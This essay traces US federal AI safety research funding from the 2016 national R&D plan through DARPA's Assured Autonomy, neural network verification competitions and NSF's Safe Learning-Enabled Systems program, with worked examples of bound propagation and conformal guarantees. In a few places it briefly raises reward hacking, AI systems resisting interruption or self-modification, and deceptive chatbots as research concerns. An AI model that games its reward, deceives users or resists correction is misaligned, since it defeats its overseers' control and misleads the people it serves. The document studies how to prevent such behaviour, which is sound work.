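| Problem | Workshop speakers | Amodei and colleagues | Safety section of the research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that miss what people want | Many | Side effects; reward hacking | Goal misspecification |
| Conditions nobody prepared for | Horvitz, Dietterich | Distributional shift | Complex and uncertain environments |
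| Supervision that costs too much | Amodei, summarizing the paper | Scalable oversight | No entry |
| Dangerous trial and error | Amodei, summarizing the paper | Safe exploration | No entry |
| Decisions nobody can explain | Launchbury, Matheny | No entry | Explainability and transparency |
| Systems that modify themselves | Mallah | No entry | Long-term safety and value alignment |

The workshop could still have influenced the plan through the people who wrote it. Matheny co-chaired the task force and Launchbury was a member. They may have learned something in Pittsburgh, or just given the same opinions in both places. The safety section cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the White House could also have heard of the paper in other ways. Google, its sister company X and the Future of Life Institute all recommended the paper in their written replies to OSTP's request for information,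 which drew 161 responses.

The workshop therefore earns the middle grade, because officials used it in the public report to explain and support a policy they were already developing. The highest grade is not justified unless someone finds a solicitation that cites the workshop or a program manager who credits it with a new program. The plan did not commit any agency to a solicitation. Its two recommendations were to develop a framework for coordinating research and to study the AI workforce. The closest thing to a call for research came from Matheny, who invited the audience in Pittsburgh to send IARPA proposals for large projects or small preliminary studies.

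Federal working groups kept the safety strategy, along with the other six, when they revised the plan in 2019, as MeriTalk reported in *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs*. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed it, before the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new plan. But a heading as broad as "ensure the safety and security of AI systems" is easy to keep because it rules out so little. In the cover letter to the Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), Michael Kratsios of OSTP wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas" for agencies to fund.

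### Too narrow or too speculative

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI more capable than people, welcomed the October report even though it had concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy." In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It was pleased that the government had acknowledged the debate and advised investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

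The outside advice in the written comments that MIRI collected varied widely. The comments arrived before the October report, so they concern the scope the government should choose. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussions. The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. AAAI reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but it wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The public report adopted the idea of this discipline but did not include funding for it.

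Others wanted a wider scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four topics that were ready for research: scalable oversight, reward hacking, learning what users value, and building systems that don't resist interruption. The Future of Life Institute asked for more money for these topics and for more theoretical work, such as how to reason about agents more capable than oneself. The research plan included one paragraph on long-term safety, which called for ways to confine systems during evaluation and to keep their values stable if they rewrite themselves. Elsewhere in the plan, the government encouraged research toward general AI. *Recommendations to OSTP*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later urged caution about pursuing such research at all.

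The National Science and Technology Council defended its narrow scope by arguing that the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified, and that work on current risks would prepare people for later ones. The second claim is plausible for reward hacking, because a program that cheats at a video game can teach researchers something about how a more capable one might cheat. It is much less plausible for confinement, because a cleaning robot doesn't need to be confined. The research plan called for work on confinement anyway, so it evidently did not rely on near-term engineering to cover everything.

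The narrow scope also depended on a forecast. In the public report's cover letter, two senior White House officials wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. A footnote cites a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or higher. An official who took those odds seriously could still have spent most of the budget on near-term accidents, but would have had good reason to give long-term safety more than a paragraph.

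## Assured autonomy and the choice of mathematical proof as the method

The 2016 federal plan called for safe AI but did not specify how agencies should achieve it. The following year DARPA chose to work on the safety of vehicles that learn, and largely settled on mathematical proof as the method. The choice of method matters because a call for proofs will attract few bids on the parts of the problem that nobody can state mathematically.

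DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy program on August 16, 2017. Sandeep Neema, its program manager, repeated the complaint that existing safety standards did not suit machines that work unsupervised or keep learning in service. A popular alternative was to show that a driverless vehicle has no more accidents per mile than a human driver, but this could take millions of physical trials over decades. Simulation cuts the number of trials but gives little confidence about rare, catastrophic events. Neema wanted tools to produce evidence that a system meets explicitly stated goals, and to update that evidence as the system changed.

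Neema's slides for the January 2021 ARLIS workshop show how the program divided the work. Some contractors gathered evidence before a system entered service, using formal verification and automatically generated simulation tests. Others built monitors for use during operation or developed methods for assembling assurance cases. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle center provided the test platforms. The program therefore preferred proof but also funded other kinds of evidence.

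### How a proof about a neural network works

An engineer starts with a safe set, the states the aircraft is allowed to be in, such as every position within two meters of a taxiway's center line. To keep the aircraft in that set, the engineer writes a specification for the neural network that steers it, such as "for every sensor reading in this range, the steering command stays below 2." Software then calculates bounds, a range that must contain every output the network could give for those readings. If the whole range is below 2, the software has proved the specification for infinitely many inputs at once.

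A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

If a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b + 0.5), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. It is largest in the opposite case, 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU does not change them and the output lies in [1.0, 1.6]. This proves that the output stays below the limit of 2 for every allowed a and b. Testing a million pairs would not prove this, because other pairs would remain unchecked.

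Now suppose the next layer subtracts this neuron's output from that of an identical copy. The true answer is always 0. But software that tracks only the ranges treats each output as any number between 1.0 and 1.6, ignoring that the two are always equal. It calculates a minimum of 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 and a maximum of 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. If the specification requires the result to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the software cannot confirm that it does and returns "unknown." The method doesn't produce false proofs, because its bounds may be too wide but are never too narrow.

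Real networks rarely contain identical copies, but the neurons in a layer usually share inputs, so their outputs are related, and the lost information adds up from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of a layer that replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. If both numbers start between −1 and 1 and pass through ten such layers, with no ReLUs, the simple method doubles the range at each layer and ends with [−1,024, 1,024]. But every two layers together only double the numbers that enter them, so the true range is [−32, 32].

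Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect in small image classifiers by replacing a more precise method with simple ranges for some intermediate steps. The bounds barely changed in a two-layer network, but they moved by as much as 5.6 in a four-layer network and 792 in a six-layer one.

The more precise method records each neuron's output as a formula in the original inputs. Both copies in the example then have the formula 2a − b + 0.5, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0. Recording the output this way is harder when a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive. If the input x lies between −1 and 3, the software has to enclose the bend in ReLU between straight lines, and the upper line is ¾(x + 1). At x = 0 that line gives 0.75, although the true output is 0, and these errors accumulate.

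The software can reduce them by splitting the problem into cases. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four smaller boxes. In each box the neuron's output varies by only 0.3, so even the simple method puts the difference between the copies in [−0.3, 0.3] and proves the limit of 0.5. Five inputs would need 32 boxes. A small color image contains 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

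For images, software usually splits on the ReLUs instead, treating each uncertain one first as positive and then as negative. Forty uncertain ReLUs give up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about 1.1 trillion. Good software eliminates most cases early, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. Proof removes the need to test every input, but the number of cases can still double with each uncertain ReLU, the same kind of growth that the Pentagon's testers faced.

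### What the program produced

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle at the end of the 18-month first phase. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on a small test aircraft that steered itself along an airfield. The safety software detected an obstacle and found a way around it, and when the camera's view was obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. The Berkeley team also built VerifAI, a toolkit for designing and analyzing systems that use machine learning.

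HRL Laboratories used computer-checked proofs on an Army vehicle whose learned component separated the ground from obstacles in laser scans. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt's main tool, ALC, helps engineers design, train and verify learned components in one place. Neema said important work remained before anyone could use these technologies in the field.

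The demonstrations show that the tools could run on real vehicles, but DARPA's account gives no failure rates, so it is difficult to tell how much safer the tools made the vehicles. The live aircraft test also relied heavily on monitors that detected trouble and switched to a safe response, an approach the Pentagon's testers had recommended in 2015. A monitor that stops an aircraft when its camera is blocked is useful even if nobody has proved anything about the vision network.

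The program also helped build a research community. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a public toolbox, safety workshops and a neural network verification competition among the program's results. The program's website includes *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, on a 2019 contest for networks that control physical systems, and *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, on a contest with twelve teams.

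It is unclear how much credit DARPA deserves for the verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers started the competition in 2020 to compare methods and bring the field together. There is at least an institutional link, because Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, one of the program's contractors, co-wrote that report and the next one.

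The competition may be the program's most useful legacy. It gives researchers standard file formats, comparable hardware and a public record of what each tool can do, which none of the Pentagon's lists of challenges provided. It was still running in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round held in Lisbon.

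### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools. Its networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 138 million. The examples below, from Kaulen and colleagues, show why parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers that can vary | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice to turn obeys written rules |
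| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

People entered networks of these sizes, but the tools did not solve every problem. Fewer than half of the teams voted to put the vision transformers and the large classifier in the main track. The winning tool in the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082.

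A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. The team that entered the two vision transformers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks labeled only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 13,000 times the size of either.

Many of the properties also cover very small changes. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the tool has to prove that a classifier still recognizes an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. That guarantee is true, but it gives little information about what happens when the robot turns around.

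Research in 2026 improved the tools without removing these limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights across two graphics processors and proved a property of an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights. They also found that other data often took up more memory than the weights. For a six-layer network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the software needed about 1.5 gigabytes for the adjustable slopes of its bounding lines. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that tools that carry bounds through the network have won every recent competition. In November, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposed keeping more information about how neurons' values are related, which takes some extra computing.

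The verifiers can also make mistakes. Under the competition's strictest scoring, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave none. The organizers found that a counterexample could break a rule on one computer and not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. An aircraft maker relying on a proof would need to know that it applied to the aircraft's onboard computer.

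### What the workshops of 2019 and 2020 added

Two years after DARPA announced its program, the Computing Community Consortium began a series of three workshops on the same subject, held in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2019, in Phoenix in February 2020 and online in July 2020. According to Topcu's slides on the results, *Assured Autonomy*, two interagency groups had requested the workshops, one on robotics and autonomous systems and the other on computer-controlled physical systems. Both groups belong to NITRD, the program through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. The consortium's parent body, the Computing Research Association, planned a roadmap for "building and refining research and development programs," according to its *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series*.

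Proof was only one of several subjects at the workshops. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2* (2020) lists verification as one of five panels, alongside AI, ethics and policy, security and privacy, and human interaction. The only participant from a frontier AI company was Alexander Ray of OpenAI, who attended the Phoenix meeting.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, October 2020) presented 13 findings, beginning with "No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance." It also found that evidence of safety holds only for the conditions it assumes, that researchers need better ways to measure progress, and that the country needs a national research strategy. The report then described needs in nine areas. The last column of this table covers which of them count as named problems.

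| Area | What the report asked for | Specific enough for a call? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and verification | Precise requirements; ways to combine guarantees from different tools into one for the whole system | Yes, for combining guarantees |
| Security | Better design and testing against hacked software, poisoned training data and misleading images | Partly |
| Certification and regulation | Specifications to certify against; clear responsibility for accidents | Partly |
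| Human-system integration and trust | Realistic test settings that measure how well people and machines work together | Yes |
| Ethics | Tools for building values into a design while allowing for differences between cultures | No |
| Privacy | Models of privacy that help designers weigh it against safety and security | Partly |
| Societal impacts | Ways to trace who gains and who loses, including indirect effects | No |
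| Education | Training that crosses disciplines; a larger and more diverse workforce | Yes, but as training |
| Governance and policy | Outside oversight, audits and reporting rules | Mostly a task for lawmakers |

A survey with 132 responses supported the education entry. Of the respondents from industry and government, 80 to 90 percent saw an urgent need for graduates trained in autonomy, but only 30 percent were confident that new hires were prepared. Academics rated machine learning as the most important topic, while employers put more weight on safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification.

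Topcu and colleagues mainly recommended that research funders create a network of institutes on autonomy. They also asked NITRD and CRA to set up a working group to plan the network and argue for it. They told researchers to treat the nine areas as connected, but did not rank them. They told universities to match their training to employers' needs.

Topcu and colleagues were more cautious about proof than the DARPA program. They thought engineers might formally verify a vehicle's control software, but that checks on neural networks used for perception "would necessarily be statistical." They recommended that designers confine components that are hard to verify and check their outputs. The competition results show that this was too pessimistic for narrow properties, since tools can now prove that some image classifiers resist small changes to an image. It still looks right for what a driver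 would want to know, whether the car will recognize pedestrians, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians.

### An agenda set or recorded

DARPA's program began more than two years before the workshops, so they cannot have caused it. Its announcement cited a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board and mentioned no workshop. The participants knew about the program. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2019), the notes from the first meeting, lists it among existing efforts to find new approaches. Darren Cofer, from the contractor Collins, described it to the audience. People from two other contractors, Galois and the University of Pennsylvania, attended at least one workshop.

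For verification, the workshops mostly recorded an agenda that DARPA was already funding. The report nevertheless stated that there was "no national research program searching for answers." The organizers may have meant a program that covered all the agencies, which DARPA's did not. Still, a reader deciding whether to fund more work needed to know what DARPA was already funding and what it had left out.

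Some participants did think the field was short of money. Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory recalled that a group of researchers had identified 26 verification challenges in 2014 but had no funding. New challenges were appearing faster than anyone was solving the old ones. Craig Lennon of the Army Research Laboratory said there was no large source of funding for assurance. These comments support the case for a program on problems outside DARPA's plan, though they came from people who worked on those problems.

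The report is harder to connect to any later program. Topcu ended the presentation of its recommendations with "Assured autonomy in NRI 4.0?", suggesting that the National Robotics Initiative might take up the subject. This shows only that the organizers hoped for agency support, not that any agency decided to provide it. The National Science Foundation later funded a program that favored the same research community, but it first held its own workshops, in 2022.

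### The case for proof and the missing specification

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks are a good example of where proof works best. They take five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and recommend a turn. A wrong recommendation could kill everyone on board, and engineers have written ten properties that the recommendations should satisfy. Dangerous encounters are too rare for flight tests to cover well, but a proof can cover every encounter in a stated range. Some of the original proofs took days or never finished, while the 2025 competition allowed about two minutes for each. DARPA's choice of method was sound for small controllers like these, with physical limits and few inputs.

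Mathematical proof transfers badly to a rule such as "do not deceive the user," which has no agreed formal specification. One possible specification is "the model never states anything it represents internally as false." To prove that a model meets it, engineers would need one program that identifies the claims in any reply and another that reads the model's beliefs from its internal numbers. Both would probably be learned systems that could be wrong. The specification would also allow a model selling a used car to say that the last owner had no accidents while leaving out three earlier ones, and it would forbid the model from writing a story in which a character lies.

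Specifications are hard to write for vehicles too. Neema's slides listed "Specifications – or lack thereof" as the first challenge, and at the first workshop Redfield doubted that anyone in the discussion could specify even obstacle avoidance. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who worked on self-driving cars, showed one in Singapore that had to cross a solid line to get past an illegally parked vehicle, so engineers must also decide which rules a car may break first. They can still prove useful properties, such as that a car keeps a minimum distance from any object its sensors detect. Distance is measurable, and even an incomplete rule about it prevents some crashes. The case for proof is weaker for deception, because an incomplete rule may miss the lies that do the most harm.

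The missing definition of deception is a bigger problem for proof than for testing, because a proof needs a definition that settles every case in advance. Testers also need to know what counts as deception, but they can start with less. People can read a thousand conversations, judge each one and argue about the difficult cases.

Researchers can also replace the broad rule with a narrower one. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark inspired partly by a European law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask. The researchers collected questions such as "are you a robot?", generated paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They drew a box around each question's paraphrases. The tools then have to prove that a classifier assigns every point in the box to that kind of question. The classifier has only about 4,000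 parameters, so the tools can handle it.

The resulting guarantee could help a company ensure that its chatbot detects the question. But it covers only the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot that writes the answer. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine can still give deceptive answers to other questions.

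Proof may be more useful for the ordinary software around a language model, which fits the 2020 report's advice to contain components that are hard to verify. A bank could give its AI assistant no direct access to accounts and send every request through a short program that blocks transfers above $500 unless the customer confirms them. Engineers could prove that the program enforces this limit whatever the assistant writes, but not that the assistant won't trick the customer into confirming.

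## The National Science Foundation's 2022 workshops and the program that followed

In the fall of 2022, NSF paid for three workshops on safe or ethical AI, which opened within about two weeks of one another. Two of them were competing for a program worth up to $40 million, but NSF did not create it. Five months after the first workshop, NSF announced a smaller program on AI safety, but the negotiations behind it had apparently begun before any of the workshops met. Most of its grants went to the kind of researchers DARPA had already been funding, although NSF's solicitation was open to many others.

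### What the workshops asked

The SafeTAI workshop, on safety and trust in AI-enabled systems, met over Zoom on September 22 and 23. According to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, the organizers approached the subject mainly through theory and formal verification. CPS-VO is an online hub for researchers who study cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a car or a power grid. Its *Program Co-Chairs* lists one organizer from verification, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, and two from machine learning, Jerry Zhu of the University of Wisconsin and Kate Saenko of Boston University. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA gave a keynote on AI that soldiers could trust with their lives, and Deborah Raji of Mozilla and Berkeley gave one on auditing algorithms that harm people.

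Attendees then worked in groups of four to six. On the first day they discussed definitions and risks, and on the second they proposed solutions and research directions. The organizers did not give them a list of problems to start from.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held its workshop on "provably safe and beneficial" AI from October 7 to 9, with $93,856 in NSF funding. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists 51 attendees, from fields including control theory, philosophy, health care and law. Russell, CHAI's director, argued that engineers need to prove a system will work in unexpected situations, because neural networks fail in ways nobody predicts. CHAI's researchers had recently beaten Go programs stronger than any human player, using a strategy that no human would fall for. The workshop therefore also considered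 building AI from parts whose meaning engineers can state and check.

According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, the workshop's main goal was to produce a research roadmap. NSF would use it, along with a report from a sister workshop, to decide whether to fund a program of up to $40 million over three years. The University of Maryland ran the sister workshop, on the ethical design of AI. Raschid's *C-Accel Track Recommendation* reported its results and recommended that NSF fund the topic in 2023.

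SafeTAI's organizers also promised a public report, but neither that report nor CHAI's roadmap is easy to find. This table therefore compares the questions SafeTAI and CHAI set for their participants with the themes in Maryland's published report.

| Workshop | Question or theme | Specific enough to fund and to exclude other work? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeTAI | What safety and trust mean, and what threatens them | No |
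| SafeTAI | Candidate solutions and research directions | No |
| Berkeley | Which demonstration projects to attempt over the next few years | Not until someone names the projects |
| Berkeley | Whether transparent, well-defined parts could add up to general AI | Yes |
| Berkeley | How to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI can't run | Yes |
| Maryland | How to turn people's values into measures and design constraints | Yes |
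| Maryland | Tools that let outsiders audit AI as fast as companies update it | Yes |
| Maryland | Education and training | Yes, but as training |

CHAI asked the most ambitious questions. Keeping unsafe AI off the world's computers would require chip makers and governments as well as researchers, so a grant program alone could have produced a design but not put it into practice. Maryland's themes were more modest and closer to products that a company might use.

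The Maryland group left formal verification to Berkeley but had doubts about it. Raschid wrote that proving a system behaves ethically requires a degree of detail about ethical behavior that is "perhaps implausibly high." Most self-driving cars, for example, represent only volumes of space to avoid, not pedestrians, so nobody can program them with a rule about how to treat pedestrians of different ages. This is the problem of the missing specification again, but here the machine may also lack the concepts in the rule.

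### What NSF chose instead

The $40 million would have come from NSF's Convergence Accelerator, which picked a few topics each year and paid teams to turn research on them into practical products. According to NSF's *Program model*, the agency first paid for workshops on promising ideas and used their findings to develop the final topics. For 2023, NSF funded workshops on eleven ideas and settled on three topics: fair access to water, chemical sensors, and designs that copy nature. NSF named five workshops as sources for these topics, none of them about AI safety.

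The call for proposals followed in May 2023, with $36 million for all three topics, according to HigherGov's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Phases 1 and 2 for the 2023 Cohort* (2023). The average was $12 million per topic, so AI safety probably had little chance of getting $40 million. There is no sign that NSF took up the topic later, and the government archived its listing for the *NSF Convergence Accelerator* in June 2025.

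NSF explained why it picked its topics but did not discuss the others. One possible reason for its choices is that the Accelerator wanted results people could use within a few years, and a water filter fits that goal better than a proof that an AI system is beneficial. But that doesn't explain why NSF also passed over Maryland's checklists and auditing tools.

The outcome is still unusually good evidence about the workshops' influence, because the organizers described the decision in advance, other topics competed for the same money, and NSF announced the winners. The Berkeley and Maryland workshops did not change what the Accelerator funded. They may have had other benefits, such as introducing researchers to each other, but the Accelerator's choices can't show that.

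### A program negotiated with a philanthropic funder

NSF published a different solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on February 27, 2023. It offered $20 million over two fiscal years, with proposals due in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $1.5 million each. Only American universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply.

NSF ran the program with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, whose focus areas include potential risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned total, for NSF to distribute to researchers. The partners could observe the review of proposals and read the unsigned reviews, but NSF alone made the awards. The partners therefore had their best chance to influence the program before the solicitation appeared, while the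 three organizations were agreeing on what it would fund.

*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, says that the solicitation came "after a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support was essential. If that is right, the talks began in early 2022, about half a year before SafeTAI. A commenter concluded that the program was separate from the Convergence Accelerator, which was still choosing its topics. The program's list of four contacts supports this, because it does not include the NSF official responsible for the Berkeley workshop's grant.

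SafeTAI has a closer link to the program. Pavithra Prabhakar, an NSF program director on leave from Kansas State University, opened the workshop with a ten-minute talk on its goals. Five months later, Prabhakar was one of the four contacts for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. So at least one official who worked on the program knew NSF's goals for the workshop and could have heard what the participants said.

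The overlap does not show that the workshop led to the program. Prabhakar may have helped organize SafeTAI because NSF was already planning a program and wanted to know who might apply. NSF did not mention either workshop in the program's solicitation. SafeTAI could have affected details, such as the requirement to test a method on a working system, but showing that would require a draft from before September 2022. On the available evidence, SafeTAI at most gave NSF reasons and contacts for a choice it was already making. Open Philanthropy's money is more likely to have changed what NSF funded.

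### What NSF asked for and what it funded

NSF defined its subject broadly. A learning-enabled system could be a vehicle, a medical tool, a program used in finance or criminal justice, or a general model that others would build on. Unsafe behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives," which covers the reward hacking that worried Amodei and colleagues in 2016. NSF doubted that anyone could verify a learned component for every possible input. It suggested testing on realistic but pessimistic data, monitoring systems in use, and sometimes reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, a form of interpretability.

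The agency ruled out research on securing systems against attackers. It also ruled out proposals that would increase safety mainly by making a system more accurate at standard tasks. The LessWrong announcement described this as excluding any research that would greatly advance AI's capabilities. A commenter replied that the wording was narrower and might still allow, for example, work that made a model more aware of its own situation. The commenter was right about the text, since NSF's rule covered how a proposal would increase safety, not whether it would also advance capabilities.

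The application form was much more restrictive than the list of subjects. Every proposal needed sections on the system's components, the reasons for its safety goal, a safety plan and a validation plan, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these. The safety plan had to set out the conditions under which the system would be safe. A researcher working on self-driving cars can do this easily, for example by stating that the car will stay in its lane as long as the camera works and the road isn't icy. Someone studying what the neurons in a language model represent may have no comparable safety claim to make, at least at the start.

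On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced a first round of $10.9 million for eleven projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The table sorts them by main subject, based on NSF's published descriptions. The last column covers the second round less directly, using talks from a 2025 workshop. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists short talks by twenty-one funded researchers, and nine of the talks don't appear to match any first-round project. The column counts those nine talks, which may differ from the number of awards because two talks could come from the same grant.

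| Main subject | First-round awards, 2023 | Talks on other funded projects, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and other autonomous machines | 4 | 3 |
| General methods for machines that learn while acting | 3 | 1 |
| Generative AI, such as chatbots | 2 | 0 |
| Power grids | 1 | 0 |
| Recognizing unfamiliar data | 1 | 0 |
| Learning goals and norms from people | 0 | 2 |
| Editing models; networks that process graphs | 0 | 2 |
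| Long-term effects of AI on people | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

Eight of the eleven first-round projects dealt with physical machines or methods for controlling them. Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that would watch a robot or self-driving car and intervene when necessary, much like the run-time assurance in the Pentagon's 2015 strategy. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* defines safety as avoiding accidents such as collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. Of the two projects on generative AI, one was at Harvard and the other was shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois. None of the first-round descriptions mentions interpretability, and no project was mainly about health care, finance or criminal justice.

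The later talks were more varied. Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University spoke on aligning a machine's norms with people's, and Daniel Brown of the University of Utah spoke on learning a safe reward when the evidence is uncertain. Both subjects are close to alignment as alignment researchers define it.

The emphasis on machines may have come from the required sections, which suited control engineers because they routinely write down safe states and operating conditions. These engineers may also have applied in greater numbers, or the reviewers may have preferred work they recognized. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed. A long list of eligible subjects was not enough to produce a varied set of projects.

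### A guarantee that falls short of proof

The program also funded work other than formal verification. One of the University of Pennsylvania's projects had "conformal" in its title, a term for methods that use past errors to bound future ones. These methods work for a neural network of any size because they don't depend on its internal workings.

Suppose a robot uses a camera to estimate its distance from obstacles. Engineers compare 99 of its estimates with the true distances and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 95th error is 40 centimeters. If the next situation is drawn in the same way as the first 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 95. The engineers therefore program the robot to stay an extra 40 centimeters from every obstacle, and this margin will be large enough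 at least 95 percent of the time.

To reach 99 percent, the engineers would have to use the largest of the 99 errors, which might be two meters. A robot that keeps two meters away from everything can't get through a doorway. The guarantee also no longer holds if they measured in clear weather and the robot is now in fog, because the new situation doesn't resemble the old ones. A formal proof would not depend on how often each input occurs, but it may not be feasible for a large vision network.

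### The community that was ready to apply

Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) that most of the program's investigators "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods." Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system toward a desired state by measuring and correcting it.

NSF had helped build this community. It held a workshop on cyber-physical systems in 2006 and by 2009 had a grant program in the field, which gave these researchers years of practice writing proposals for the agency. SafeTAI used the community's website, and staff at Vanderbilt handled the arrangements. The overlap continued in the second round. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes an award for 2024 to 2027 that draws on control theory, groups of autonomous machines and formal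 methods.

NSF was also paying for similar work outside the program. CPS-VO's *Model-Based Verification for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a 2024 grant for software that searches simulations for cases where an AI-controlled machine breaks a rule. The University of Virginia's first-round project had a similar aim for self-driving cars. CPS-VO's *Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes another grant, which supports research on medical devices at Vanderbilt until 2029. CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* covers a third, for work on designing and verifying AI-controlled machines part by part.

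This weakens the case that the program funded neglected problems. Other NSF programs could probably have funded some of the projects on vehicles and robots, though perhaps later or with less money. The projects on generative AI and human norms are more likely to have depended on the program, but they were a minority. Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million because of potential risks from advanced AI, but much of the resulting research was about whether machines avoid collisions.

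The program's defenders could fairly reply that collisions kill people and that general methods often transfer. For instance, a monitor that recognizes unfamiliar data might be useful in a car, a hospital or a chatbot. They could also point out that ChatGPT was only three months old in February 2023 and few university groups had a record of work on the safety of such systems, so a funder that required that work might have received weak proposals.

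### The 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania

NSF required the program's grantees to attend a yearly meeting. The meeting on February 26, 2025, at the University of Pennsylvania was also a workshop on the future of the field. By then the organizers had recognized that their community was narrow, so they also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing. About 80 people took part. Two came from companies, IBM Research and Galois, and nobody came from a frontier AI company.

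The participants split into four working groups. The group on defining safety distinguished between keeping a machine out of bad states, protecting it from attackers, and keeping the people who deal with it safe. It agreed that how serious an action is depends on where it happens. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill in the home of a person who needs assistance may hurt someone. The group asked for specification languages that could express such differences, and for shared benchmarks.

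The group on design complained that researchers usually protect vision systems against tiny numerical changes to an image, while real cameras have to deal with rain, fog and objects that people have altered. For medicine, it wanted statistical methods that stay valid when developers retrain a model on data from new patients. The group on safety analysis observed that statistical guarantees can miss rare events, and that worst-case guarantees built on exaggerated worst cases may make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

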